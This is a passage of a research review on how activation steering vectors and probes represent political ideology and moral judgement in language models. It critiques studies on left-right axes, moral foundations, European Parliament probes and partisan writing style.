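On held-out statements, the best probes for Llama 3 8B were 98.7 per cent accurate on economic issues, 99.1 on diplomatic, 96.5 on social and 91.6 on civil. Probes did worst on civil issues in all eight models, perhaps because of the awkward labels. A probe trained on left and right without separating the dimensions also did well.

The single-axis probe became less accurate on statements from outside the dataset, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. These statements were based on the 8values questionnaire and a media-bias exercise on AllSides. The result is the study's best evidence for splitting the axis, but 8values had also supplied the concepts for the training statements, so the test was not entirely independent of the specialised probes' training data.

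The researchers also tested each specialised probe on the outside statements from all four dimensions together. A purely economic probe should do little better than chance on statements about religion. If it does well, it is detecting a general difference between left and right, which would be evidence against separate directions.

### Does steering one dimension leave the others alone?

This study used slightly different vectors for recognition and steering. For recognition, the researchers added the words "The leaning is" after each statement before reading the activation. They left these words out for steering, so the accuracy figures don't directly apply to the vectors that changed the model's answers.

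In one steering test, Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether a statement in favour of taxing the rich to help the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, then converted the activation at each layer into its most likely next words. Without steering, the model leaned towards "positive", and leftward steering strengthened this. Rightward steering made "negative" the most likely word until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, as in "This is a subjective question". The researchers think the model's trained caution overrode the steered opinion. Steering also moved Mistral's full answer about inherited wealth in both directions. With the left vector, the answer cast doubt on whether inheritance reflects personal effort. Some topics, including health care, were hard to steer.

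All these examples are economic. The paper doesn't show whether economic steering also changes the model's answers on immigration, free speech or religion, so it hasn't shown that the vectors have separate effects. Testing this would require steering along each of the four dimensions and measuring the answers on all four. In the resulting four-by-four table, separate vectors would give large changes on the diagonal and almost none elsewhere.

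*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) offers a way to score such a table. A judge compares steered and unsteered answers and decides which one emphasises each value more. The score is

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

where the target effect is how often the steered answer wins on the intended value, and spillover is how often it wins on the others, on average. A vector that wins 80 per cent of the time on its target and 50 per cent elsewhere scores 30 points, while one that wins 80 per cent on everything scores zero. For politics, the judge should say which answer is further left, and the researcher should report each dimension separately. If steering moved foreign policy left in 80 per cent of comparisons and religion left in only 20 per cent, the average would be 50 and would hide both shifts.

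The cosine between two directions may help predict spillover, which is how much steering along one affects answers about the other. Earlier work by Kozlowski and Boutyline, cited in *Persona Perspectives*, found that it was a strong predictor in models without an assigned role. But roles change the cosines. In Llama 3.1 8B, "hard" (as opposed to "soft") and "conservative" had a cosine of 0.39 when the model played a conservative and 0.08 when it played a liberal. When the model played a liberal, words that leaned towards "liberal" also tended to lean towards "good" (r = 0.75), whereas with no role the two were unrelated. Vectors that look separate in a neutral conversation may therefore overlap when a user asks for a partisan speech.

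### Dimensions that move together under a prompt

Political views also seem to be linked in larger models. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used prompts instead of vectors on seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 12 personas, covering four positions (economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. The models answered 70 questions, scored on four axes much like those of Hu and colleagues. Each model answered every question ten times per persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses.

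The choice of persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores, and the choice of model for under 3 per cent. As Bućan and colleagues acknowledge, the first figure is high partly because they designed the personas to be far apart. But persona also accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on the diplomatic axis, even though none of the personas targeted foreign policy. This suggests that a model asked for one set of views fills in others. However, the figure doesn't show which personas were responsible, and some of the descriptions, of up to 250 words, may have hinted at nationalism.

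Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. People who want a hardline approach to social order may also tend to favour national sovereignty, so a researcher simulating voters would want the model to reproduce that link. A researcher trying to change only the model's view of the minimum wage would not want its other views to shift. Some related concepts are only weakly linked. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors for moral concerns shifted political self-placement as theory predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

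### One vector on a two-axis test

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered models with a single liberal–conservative vector and measured the result on the two axes of the Political Compass. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked every question with 11 paraphrased instructions. Before steering, they tested seven models in 14 languages. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, though less consistently in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian.

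They then steered Llama 3.1 8B. Using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, they trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads and chose the 256 heads whose probes were most accurate. The best probe reached 90 per cent accuracy. For each chosen head, they took the difference between its mean activations on liberal and conservative texts, scaled it to length 1, and multiplied it by the head's standard deviation along that direction and by a strength of 25. In English, this moved the model's compass position in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The same vectors also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

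That transfer fits the results of *Navigating the digital spectrum*, in which changing the language often moved a model's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the political personas in the same arrangement. The models seem to apply roughly the same political map in each language. But steering also made many answers unusable, as the averages at strength 25 show:

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
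|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The paper labels these figures as counts, which would be out of 62 propositions, but its text treats similar figures as percentages, so liberal steering in Turkish ruined either just over half of the answers or a third. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data in each language may explain the differences. But Slovenian held up much better than French, even though French is one of the eight languages Llama 3.1 officially supports and Slovenian is not.

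Unusable answers can also distort a model's measured position. If they add nothing to the compass's weighted sum, having many of them pulls the total back towards the test's starting point, so a model that has stopped answering can appear to have become moderate.

The experiment also doesn't show whether economic and social views share a direction inside the model. Texts labelled liberal or conservative usually contain both kinds of view, so a vector built from them may combine two separate directions. Building a separate vector for each kind of view could test this.

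### Is the centre of the compass neutral?

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem and colleagues built separate economic and social vectors to bring a model's scores on both axes closer to zero. Their ensemble, which combines vectors from five layers, cut measured social bias by about 50 per cent but economic bias by less than 5. Vectors from single layers cut economic bias by up to 30 per cent but social bias by less than 5. The paper mentions some entanglement between the two axes but doesn't measure how much steering along one changed scores on the other.

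Its main measure of bias counts words from two lists:

bias = (words from one side − words from the other) / (all listed words)

Replies that contain no listed words score zero. "The state should own the railways" would therefore count as neutral, and "Capitalism has failed" would count as fully right-wing, because "capitalism" is on the right-wing list. The measure of improvement also leaves out the sign of the score, so a model that moved from 0.8 on one side to 0.4 on the other would appear to have halved its bias.

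A second measure uses a classifier to judge how strongly a reply agrees or disagrees with a statement. It probably produced the Urdu results, since the word-count measure can't exceed 1. Steering changed Mistral's economic score from 2.5 to 0.0 and DeepSeek's from −1.0 to 0.0. A push to the left or right should have moved both scores the same way, since the paper gives a single positive strength of 1.0, unless the researchers reversed the vector for one model. Vaguer replies could explain the result, because the classifier also gives a score near zero when it can't tell whether a reply agrees or disagrees. The study's quality score might not detect vague replies, since it checks length, variety of words and grammar, but not whether the reply answers the question.

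Suppose the measurement were perfect and the model really scored zero. The Political Compass has no neutral option, so a model that answers every question can only reach the centre if its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Aldahoul and colleagues showing that a moderate average can hide extreme positions on particular topics. To detect this, a researcher can report the average size of the positions alongside the average position:

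average position = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

average size = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ|

Steering could make a model's answers stronger without moving its dot on the compass. For example, if a model gave neutral answers to four questions, scoring 0 on each, and steering changed those scores to 2, −2, 2 and −2, its average position would stay at 0 while the average size of its scores rose from 0 to 2.

The middle position is also a political position. Recommending an $11 minimum wage conflicts with the views of both people who want $15 and people who want no minimum at all. The middle also varies by country. Universal public health care is a left-wing demand in the United States but settled policy in much of Europe, and Hu and colleagues suspect that their mostly American news data affected how their vectors handled the subject. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality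 isn't well defined, so political bias, understood as distance from neutrality, can't be either. It proposes describing a model's ideology by the pattern of positions the model expresses, as political scientists do with people.

Developers who need a target can aim for equally good help for users on opposite sides, which is roughly what Anthropic's paired requests test. Moving a model to zero on the compass instead replaces one set of positions with another. Nadeem and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that steering may suppress legitimate perspectives or make culturally different views more alike.

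### The same attention heads in Brussels and Washington

A political direction learned from US data might not exist for other party systems. Nourji tested this with the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, which had 695 members from 15 countries. Nourji used left-right scores based on roll-call votes as labels, like those for Congress, and followed Kim and colleagues' method for the prompts and probes.

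| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, three US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| Best head, European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Similarity of head rankings, European Parliament and 2019–21 Congress | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The first two rows are rank correlations between predicted and actual positions. The models do much worse on Europe. They do well on American politicians from the same years, so the age of the data isn't the main reason. None of the European results reaches the 0.75 that a correct split into left and right would give on its own, so the probes don't reliably tell left from right there, let alone moderate from radical.

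Nourji suggests that the models have seen less English text about European politicians, and that the European left-right axis may not match the American one. Models' familiarity with political groups also doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, to measure how well small models predict European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a perplexity of 36.5 for both the main centre-left and the main centre-right group, 43.5 for the Greens, and 45.1 for the European Conservatives and Reformists.

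For the last row of the table, Nourji ranked all the heads in a model by how well they predicted American positions, ranked them again for European ones, and correlated the two rankings. The heads that do best for Congress also tend to do best for the European Parliament. Name recognition alone doesn't explain this, since the rankings from a task where the models only had to spell American names backwards had correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 with the political ones.

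However, the American and European probes could use the same head but different directions within its output, which has 128 coordinates in Llama. A US steering vector would then have little effect on what the model writes about European politics, even though it acted on the right heads. A direct test would be to apply the American probe to European politicians without retraining it. Nourji instead trained new probes for Europe. Nourji also did no steering, so the result doesn't show that the heads affect what the model writes about European politics.

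The high similarity could also mean that these heads carry many kinds of information about politicians. Ranking the heads by how well they predict a politician's age or home region from the same prompts would help check this. If the same heads ranked highest, they would not be specific to ideology.

The European data could also provide a better test of whether models have several political directions. The voting scores include a second dimension, support for or opposition to European integration, which Nourji didn't use. Opponents of integration sit on both the far left and the far right, so a researcher could build separate vectors for left-right position and integration from the same 695 people and prompts. Any angle between the two vectors could not then be due to different topics. The researcher could also steer with the integration vector and check whether the model's answers on taxes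 changed.

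## What do directions for moral questions represent?

Disputes about abortion or same-sex marriage are moral as well as political, so a researcher might try to change a model's answers with a moral vector instead of a left-right one. But "moral" can refer to at least four properties of a text, and a vector built to capture one may capture another.

| Property | One side of the contrast | Other side |
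|---|---|---|
| Moral subject matter | "The manager kept the waiters' tips" | "The manager counted the waiters' tips" |
| Moral standard | "The manager kept the waiters' tips" (fairness) | "The manager mocked a waiter's stammer" (harm) |
| Verdict | "Keeping the tips was wrong" | "Keeping the tips was acceptable" |
| Theory behind the verdict | "It was wrong because the manager had promised them the tips" | "It was wrong because the waiters couldn't pay their rent" |

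A text's moral category consists of its subject matter and the standard it uses to judge that subject, and is separate from its verdict. Two people can agree that abortion raises a moral question about harm and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. A vector that captures only the category might make a model write more about harm without shifting its stance towards either side.

### Moral Foundations Theory

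Much of the research on moral vectors takes its categories from Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others. The theory proposes that people's moral judgements draw on several innate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. It groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which concern the protection of individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which concern holding communities together. Surveys link the binding foundations with conservatism, so a model that organises moral concepts this way might have a moral direction that is also a political one. A rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, traces all moral judgement to perceived harm.

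### Vectors for care, authority and sanctity

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* built its vectors from one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand a published set of such scenes to about 200 for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. They did the same for breaches of non-moral social norms. The care vector is the difference in means between the care scenes and the social-norm scenes.

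Somebody breaks a rule in both sets of scenes, so the vector should capture which category a scene belongs to more than whether the act is right or wrong. But people may find cruelty more serious than bad manners, so the vector could also capture how wrong an act is. The researchers checked that the moral scenes weren't uniformly more negative in wording. However, the people who rated wrongness saw only the moral scenes, so their ratings can't rule out that the vector captures it.

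The researchers tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, using 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The vectors carried over from invented scenes to these real posts, but only weakly. In the seven models without instruction training, the median AUC was highest for authority, at 0.611, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.562. This means the authority vector typically ranked a post about authority above one from the social-norm baseline about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These figures come from the layer that separated the posts best, so the other layers did no better.

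To test steering, the researchers added each vector at up to 20 per cent of the activation's usual length and had the models answer a moral questionnaire with five-point ratings. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for the matching foundation rose in nearly a straight line with steering strength. This result overstates how consistent the effect is, because the researchers searched every layer for one with a good linear fit and a positive slope. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reported slope of 1.42 means that the strongest steering raised the rating by about 0.3 points.

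This test measured only the rating for the foundation being steered, so a vector that raised all of the model's ratings would have passed it. A second test partly addresses this problem. The researchers steered from authority towards care and scored each answer on a different values questionnaire relative to the model's average rating. Across six measures and 14 models, 64 of 84 shifts went the way theory predicts, such as towards benevolence and away from tradition. Random shifts would match the theory half the time on average, but some of the measures are averages of others, so the evidence is weaker than 84 separate tests would be.

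The researchers also steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each foundation, they added together the ten features closest in direction to the vector. Steering with this sum changed the ratings more than the original vector did in 17 of 20 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the original vectors.

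The features give some idea of what the vectors contain. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, and human experts checked the descriptions. Some care features responded to accounts of suffering and atrocity. But one authority feature responded to job titles containing "assistant", such as assistant professor, and one fairness feature responded to discussions of the quality of scientific studies. A model could write more about any of these topics or kinds of text without changing its moral opinions.

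### Do the foundations form two groups?

If the theory's two groups existed inside a model, the directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity should resemble one another more than they resemble those for care or fairness. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in three of Ai2's OLMo models. For each of the six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs to tell a moral sentence from a similar neutral one, and compared the probes' directions.

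In the smallest model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity at layer 7 was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. The study found no sign of the grouping at any layer of any model, although its statistical test could not have confirmed one. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.10, even if the theory's split fit best.

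*Tracing Moral Foundations* supports the same conclusion with more models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of its 14 models, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. Researchers therefore can't assume that steering a model towards one binding foundation will also steer it towards the others, or that adding the directions for all of them will make it conservative.

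The directions for loyalty and authority were similar in both studies. In the small OLMo model, though, the authority direction was almost as similar to the liberty direction (0.324) as to the loyalty direction (0.329). Liberty and authority often lead to opposite verdicts, for example on whether the police should break up a protest, but texts about either one tend to mention rules, officials and obedience. The directions therefore seem to reflect a text's topic more than the side it takes.

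All the foundation directions also have something in common. Their average cosine was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, that Reblitz-Richardson captured in the same way. If each direction consists of one shared part and one part of its own, the shared part makes up about a quarter of its squared length. The shared part could represent morality in general, or it could represent emotional charge, since a sentence about betrayal is usually more upsetting than its neutral counterpart. The comparison with non-moral concepts doesn't show which, because tense and sentiment have no obvious reason to share anything. Reblitz-Richardson suggests the missing control, which is to build directions in the same way from emotional but non-moral sentences.

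The directions also depend heavily on the choice of texts. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt them in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 30 of the published scenes, using a difference in means. The new care direction had a cosine of only 0.19 with the original, and the new and original authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. Directions for different foundations, built from the original dataset with the same formula, had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. So two care vectors from different sets of texts may have less in common than a care vector and a fairness vector from the same set. With only five scenes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise.

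Political disputes often involve a conflict between foundations, which makes them harder to represent with these directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. On average, the two relevant foundations accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. Some of the rest reflects the narrative style of the dilemmas. Still, a researcher who combined a care vector with an authority vector would probably miss most of what the model represents about such a case.

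### Moral judgement or judgement in general?

None of this shows whether models have a separate mechanism for judging that something is morally wrong. A model might use the same mechanism to judge a theft, a rude remark and a badly painted mural. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

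They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other, but the standard for "better" varies across pairs. The table paraphrases one pair for each standard.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a child who is crying | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | Checking a tent before going camping | Forgetting about the tent |
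| Etiquette | Saying hello to the host of a party | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | Trimming a mansion's hedges neatly | Hacking at the hedges |
| Evidence | Checking a surprising figure before using it | Taking the figure on trust |

The researchers also wrote descriptive pairs about how good a thing or situation is, where nobody's conduct is at issue. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference within a pair was moral.

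The models completed each phrase after either "is morally" or just "is". The researchers computed

S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

using 14 positive words such as "acceptable" and 14 negative ones such as "wrong". The model's verdict on a pair is S for the better version minus S for the worse one. A model that scores 0.4 for comforting the child and −0.3 for mocking the child has a verdict of 0.7.

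To find out which attention heads produce the verdict, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from its run on the better phrase. The change in S is that head's effect, e. At first almost every head looked moral. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones, because copying any head changed the answer more on moral pairs. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all the heads:

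share of head h = |eₕ| / Σ|e|

They then took the ten heads in each model that had seemed most strongly linked to morality on an earlier set of pairs, and compared those heads' combined share on the new moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). These heads therefore contributed about as much to judgements about tents, party guests and hedges as to judgements about cruelty.

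These heads still matter for moral verdicts. Removing their output reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral cases, it reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent. Removing ten random heads reduced that difference by 1 to 3 per cent.

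Steering gave a similar result. In all 14 models, adding a single direction at the last token of the prompt shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgements. A vector that makes a model judge an act more favourably may therefore also make it judge a harvest more favourably.

Many features that seemed moral turned out to respond to a particular word. In one dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found 91 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but the moral prompts had ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "typically". When the researchers swapped the endings, the features' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations* avoids this particular problem because it chose its features using scenes without such endings, but those features could still be responding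 to a different word or topic.

The models did represent the category of each pair. After five worked examples, they completed "is a matter of" with the annotators' standard, such as "manners", for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this weakened the verdict on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent and affected the other pairs less. The category therefore influences the verdict, but most of the verdict remains when it is removed, so a category vector would probably be a weak tool for changing a model's moral opinions.

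These results come from phrases that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as ones about mocking or comforting a crying child. Models might treat abortion differently because their training data contains confident verdicts on both sides, usually with signs of who holds each view.

### When a moral stance vector only means "good" or "bad"

A researcher might build a liberal-conservative vector from pairs such as "Abortion is acceptable" and "Abortion is wrong", and "Same-sex marriage is acceptable" and "Same-sex marriage is wrong". In every pair, the liberal text approves and the conservative text condemns. The topics cancel out in the difference in means, leaving approval minus disapproval. Liga and colleagues' shared direction suggests that such a vector would make the model approve of whatever it was asked about. The model would seem more liberal when asked about abortion, but it would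 also become more favourable to a ban on abortion.

The way to find out is to ask about opposite policies. Let a be the change in the model's approval of raising the minimum wage, and b the change in its approval of cutting it. Then

change in stance = (a − b) / 2

change in general approval = (a + b) / 2

If steering raises approval of a wage increase by 0.30 and approval of a wage cut by 0.20, the stance has moved by only 0.05 and general approval by 0.25. A researcher who asked only about the increase would report a leftward shift of 0.30.

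This objection could apply to the essays that Kim and colleagues steered. Several of their nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, are things that American liberals tend to favour, so a vector that made the model disapprove of everything would look conservative on those issues. But steering in either direction left the model in favour of the nuclear energy law, whereas a good-bad direction should have weakened its support on one side. Tam's leftward completions also favoured Medicare for All while opposing the repeal of Obamacare, whereas a model that had simply become more approving should have become more favourable to both. Each of these is a single example, so they show only that a political vector can contain more than approval.

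A stronger test would remove approval from the stance vector. The researcher could build a good-bad direction from non-moral pairs, such as those about tents and hedges, subtract the stance vector's component along it, and steer with the remaining vector. If this still changes the model's answers on abortion, and moves its views of opposite policies in opposite directions, the remaining vector contains something specific to the dispute. If the effect disappears, the original vector probably worked through general approval. As with agreement, balancing the training texts would also help. For example, the researcher could add "Cutting the minimum wage is wrong" to the liberal side.

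### Emotions and moral theories on German policy questions

A vector for emotion might affect political answers through the same general sense of good and bad. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views on concrete policies with those of the parties. Only Mistral 7B's answers varied enough to be informative. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers stayed fixed on 89 per cent of the policy statements, and Gemma 2 9B's on 95 per cent.

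Positive emotions pushed Mistral's answers to the left, and negative emotions pushed them to the right. The model may associate warmth with left-wing politics, or positive emotions may make it agree to more proposals, which would look left-wing if the left favours more of the proposals on the list. Reversing the wording of each proposal would distinguish between these explanations.

The ranking of parties by how well they matched the model's answers didn't change in any of the 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias appears in answers about particular policies and not in partisan identity. But a ranking combines answers to many questions, so it can stay the same even when quite a few answers change. The result shows that an audit based only on the closest party would have missed the effect. It is weaker evidence that the model has a partisan identity that steering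 does not change.

They also built a vector for the theory behind a verdict, contrasting deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, with consequentialism, which judges them by their results. In Mistral, it shifted answers to moral scenarios in the predicted direction (p = 0.011) but had no comparable effect on the Wahl-O-Mat or on a political compass test. In Gemma, it didn't work even on the moral scenarios. The Mistral result makes sense if the vector captures a way of justifying verdicts. A person can support a minimum wage because employers owe workers a decent living or because it reduces poverty, and switching from one reason to the other wouldn't change their answer to a question about the policy.

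## Does the vector carry a position or a way of writing?

A vector built from left-wing posts and right-wing memos captures formality along with position. Real partisan texts pose a similar risk because Democrats and Republicans differ in writing style as well as in what they support. Steering with a vector built from such texts could change the tone, layout or sources of an answer about the minimum wage without changing the recommended wage.

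### How the two parties write

Democrats and Republicans in Congress differ in tone and vocabulary. In the congressional questions collected for *C-QUERI* (2025), Democrats use more words with positive sentiment, while Republicans use more assertive words and more hedges. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) lists two-word phrases typical of each party's remarks in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "voting rights" for Democrats and "job creators" and "government spending" for Republicans. "Minimum wage" is on the Democratic list, so a probe could score any text about the minimum wage as left-leaning, even one that argues against a raise.

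The parties also link to different sources. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) examined tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to early 2022, which covers most of the period of Tam's tweets. Among links to sites in a database of trust ratings, 3.87 per cent of Republicans' links and 0.42 per cent of Democrats' went to untrustworthy sites. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) found that the more Republican politicians used the language of belief and intuition in their tweets, the more likely they were to share low-quality information. A direction that captures the tone of such tweets may therefore also capture a choice of sources.

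Tam's partisan direction seems to carry some of a way of writing as well as a position. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to examine the ten features with the largest weights for predicting a tweet's party. Five responded to recognisable political content, such as voting rights. Another responded to high-conflict rhetoric from either side, and its 30 strongest examples were split 16 to 14 between the parties. Steering along the full direction also changed the kind of document the model wrote. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model wrote something like a book blurb about Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left, and a description of a podcast episode from *The Federalist Radio Hour* when steered right.

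Kim and colleagues built the direction from politicians' names, which keeps partisan prose out of the training prompts. But their leftward steering still made essays on some issues longer.

### One model before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Meta trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, a step often called alignment training.

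Tam gave both models 84 openings, ranging from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is", and computed a partisan score at layer 18:

s = h · ω

Here ω is the direction that the earlier probe learned from congressional tweets, and positive scores are on the Republican side.

| Text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | 0.073 |
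| Republican tweets | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| The 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| The 84 prompts, Instruct model | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct model. The base model's highest score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which accounts for over a quarter of the variance. Without that prompt, the base model's scores would still be nearly three times as spread out as the Instruct model's.

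The completions differed as well. The base model wrote about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice, and called the American Civil Liberties Union "we". The Instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The base model called abortion access a right but Medicare for All a disaster, whereas the Instruct model summarised the arguments about abortion and described Medicare for All as a proposed reform.

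Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because ω comes from the Instruct model. The chat format could also explain some of the narrowing. A tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The Instruct model's completions read like chat replies, which suggests that Tam used the template. Tam recorded one activation per prompt. If it came from the last token, that token was a word such as "be" or "promotes" in the base model, but the same template marker for every prompt in the Instruct model. Activations at identical tokens would probably be similar even if training had not changed how the model represents politics.

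*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) has a similar problem in its comparison of the same two models, because the base version has no chat template. It matched the wording of the prompts, but the template still differed. For the partisan scores, running the Instruct model on the bare openings would show how much of the narrowing comes from the template.

### What does a score of 0.169 measure?

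Tam found the Instruct model's answers balanced, yet its average score is more than twice the average for Republican tweets and almost one standard deviation above it. If the score measured stance, the model would be further right than most Republican tweets.

As with Kim and colleagues' probe, a score of zero may not be neutral for other kinds of text. The score also describes the model's state after it reads an unfinished sentence, before it writes any of the answer. All 84 prompts could score high because of something they share as prompts. Partisan scores are therefore comparable between texts in the same format, but they can't establish that a chat prompt is further right than a tweet.

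To find out where the 0.169 comes from, Tam used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, which represents each activation with 64 of them. This splits the score into three parts:

s = b · ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · ω) + ε · ω

Here b is the dictionary's bias, which is the same for every text; dᵢ is the direction of feature i; zᵢ is how active that feature is; and ε is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

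| Part of the score | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

Tam interprets the bias as the average position of the congressional tweets used to train the dictionary. But the average of all the tweets must lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, and the bias, at 0.114, is outside that range.

The bias also can't explain why the prompts score higher than Republican tweets, because it adds 0.114 to both. The features and error sum to about 0.055 for the average Instruct prompt and −0.034 for the average Republican tweet, which brings the tweet's total down to 0.080. The entire gap therefore comes from the features and error. The bias's 68 per cent share of the average prompt's score reflects where the dictionary places its starting point, and another dictionary might divide the same score quite differently.

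### A feature for formal, itemised prose

The features' net contribution of 0.041 is the difference between two larger totals. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it left by 0.191. Feature 32143 adds about 0.03, which is 79 per cent of the net contribution but only about 14 per cent of the rightward push. It was the largest contributor for every prompt except the one about steak.

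The 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly contained numbered items, lettered sub-points, statistics and citations. Their topics ranged from Chinese military spending to civil rights, and 18 were by Republicans. Tam concludes that alignment training taught the model a formal, itemised style, which raises its partisan score because Republicans used that style more in the tweets. If so, a numbered list would move the score to the right even if it gave equal space to both sides.

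The label "formal discourse" comes from reading the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and such labels can mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Adding more of the feature made the disclaimers disappear, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though often not very coherently. Tam also steered with feature 32143, but the printed examples don't show whether the answers became more itemised.

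The steering experiment shows how much each feature overlaps with the partisan direction. Tam scaled the features' directions to length 1, multiplied them by a strength α of up to 6, and added them one at a time at layer 18. The table gives the change in score at α = 6.

| Direction added | Type, according to Tam | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Full partisan direction, ω | Comparison | 12.00 |
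| Anti-Biden rhetoric (9036) | Policy | 1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy (19268) | Policy | −1.28 |
| Energy, taxes and spending (25717) | Register | 1.29 |
| Institutional voice (9202) | Register | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse (32143) | Register | 0.44 |

Two of the register features change the score almost as much as the policy features do. If the labels are right, changing a text's voice can move it nearly as far along ω as changing its political content. But at least one register label is doubtful, since energy, taxes and spending are topics rather than ways of writing. The scale also seems to differ from the earlier one. Tam elsewhere gives the formal-discourse feature an alignment of 0.027 with ω, which would produce a change of 0.16 here, not 0.44, so it is safest to compare these numbers only with one another.

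### Balance as a learned way of writing

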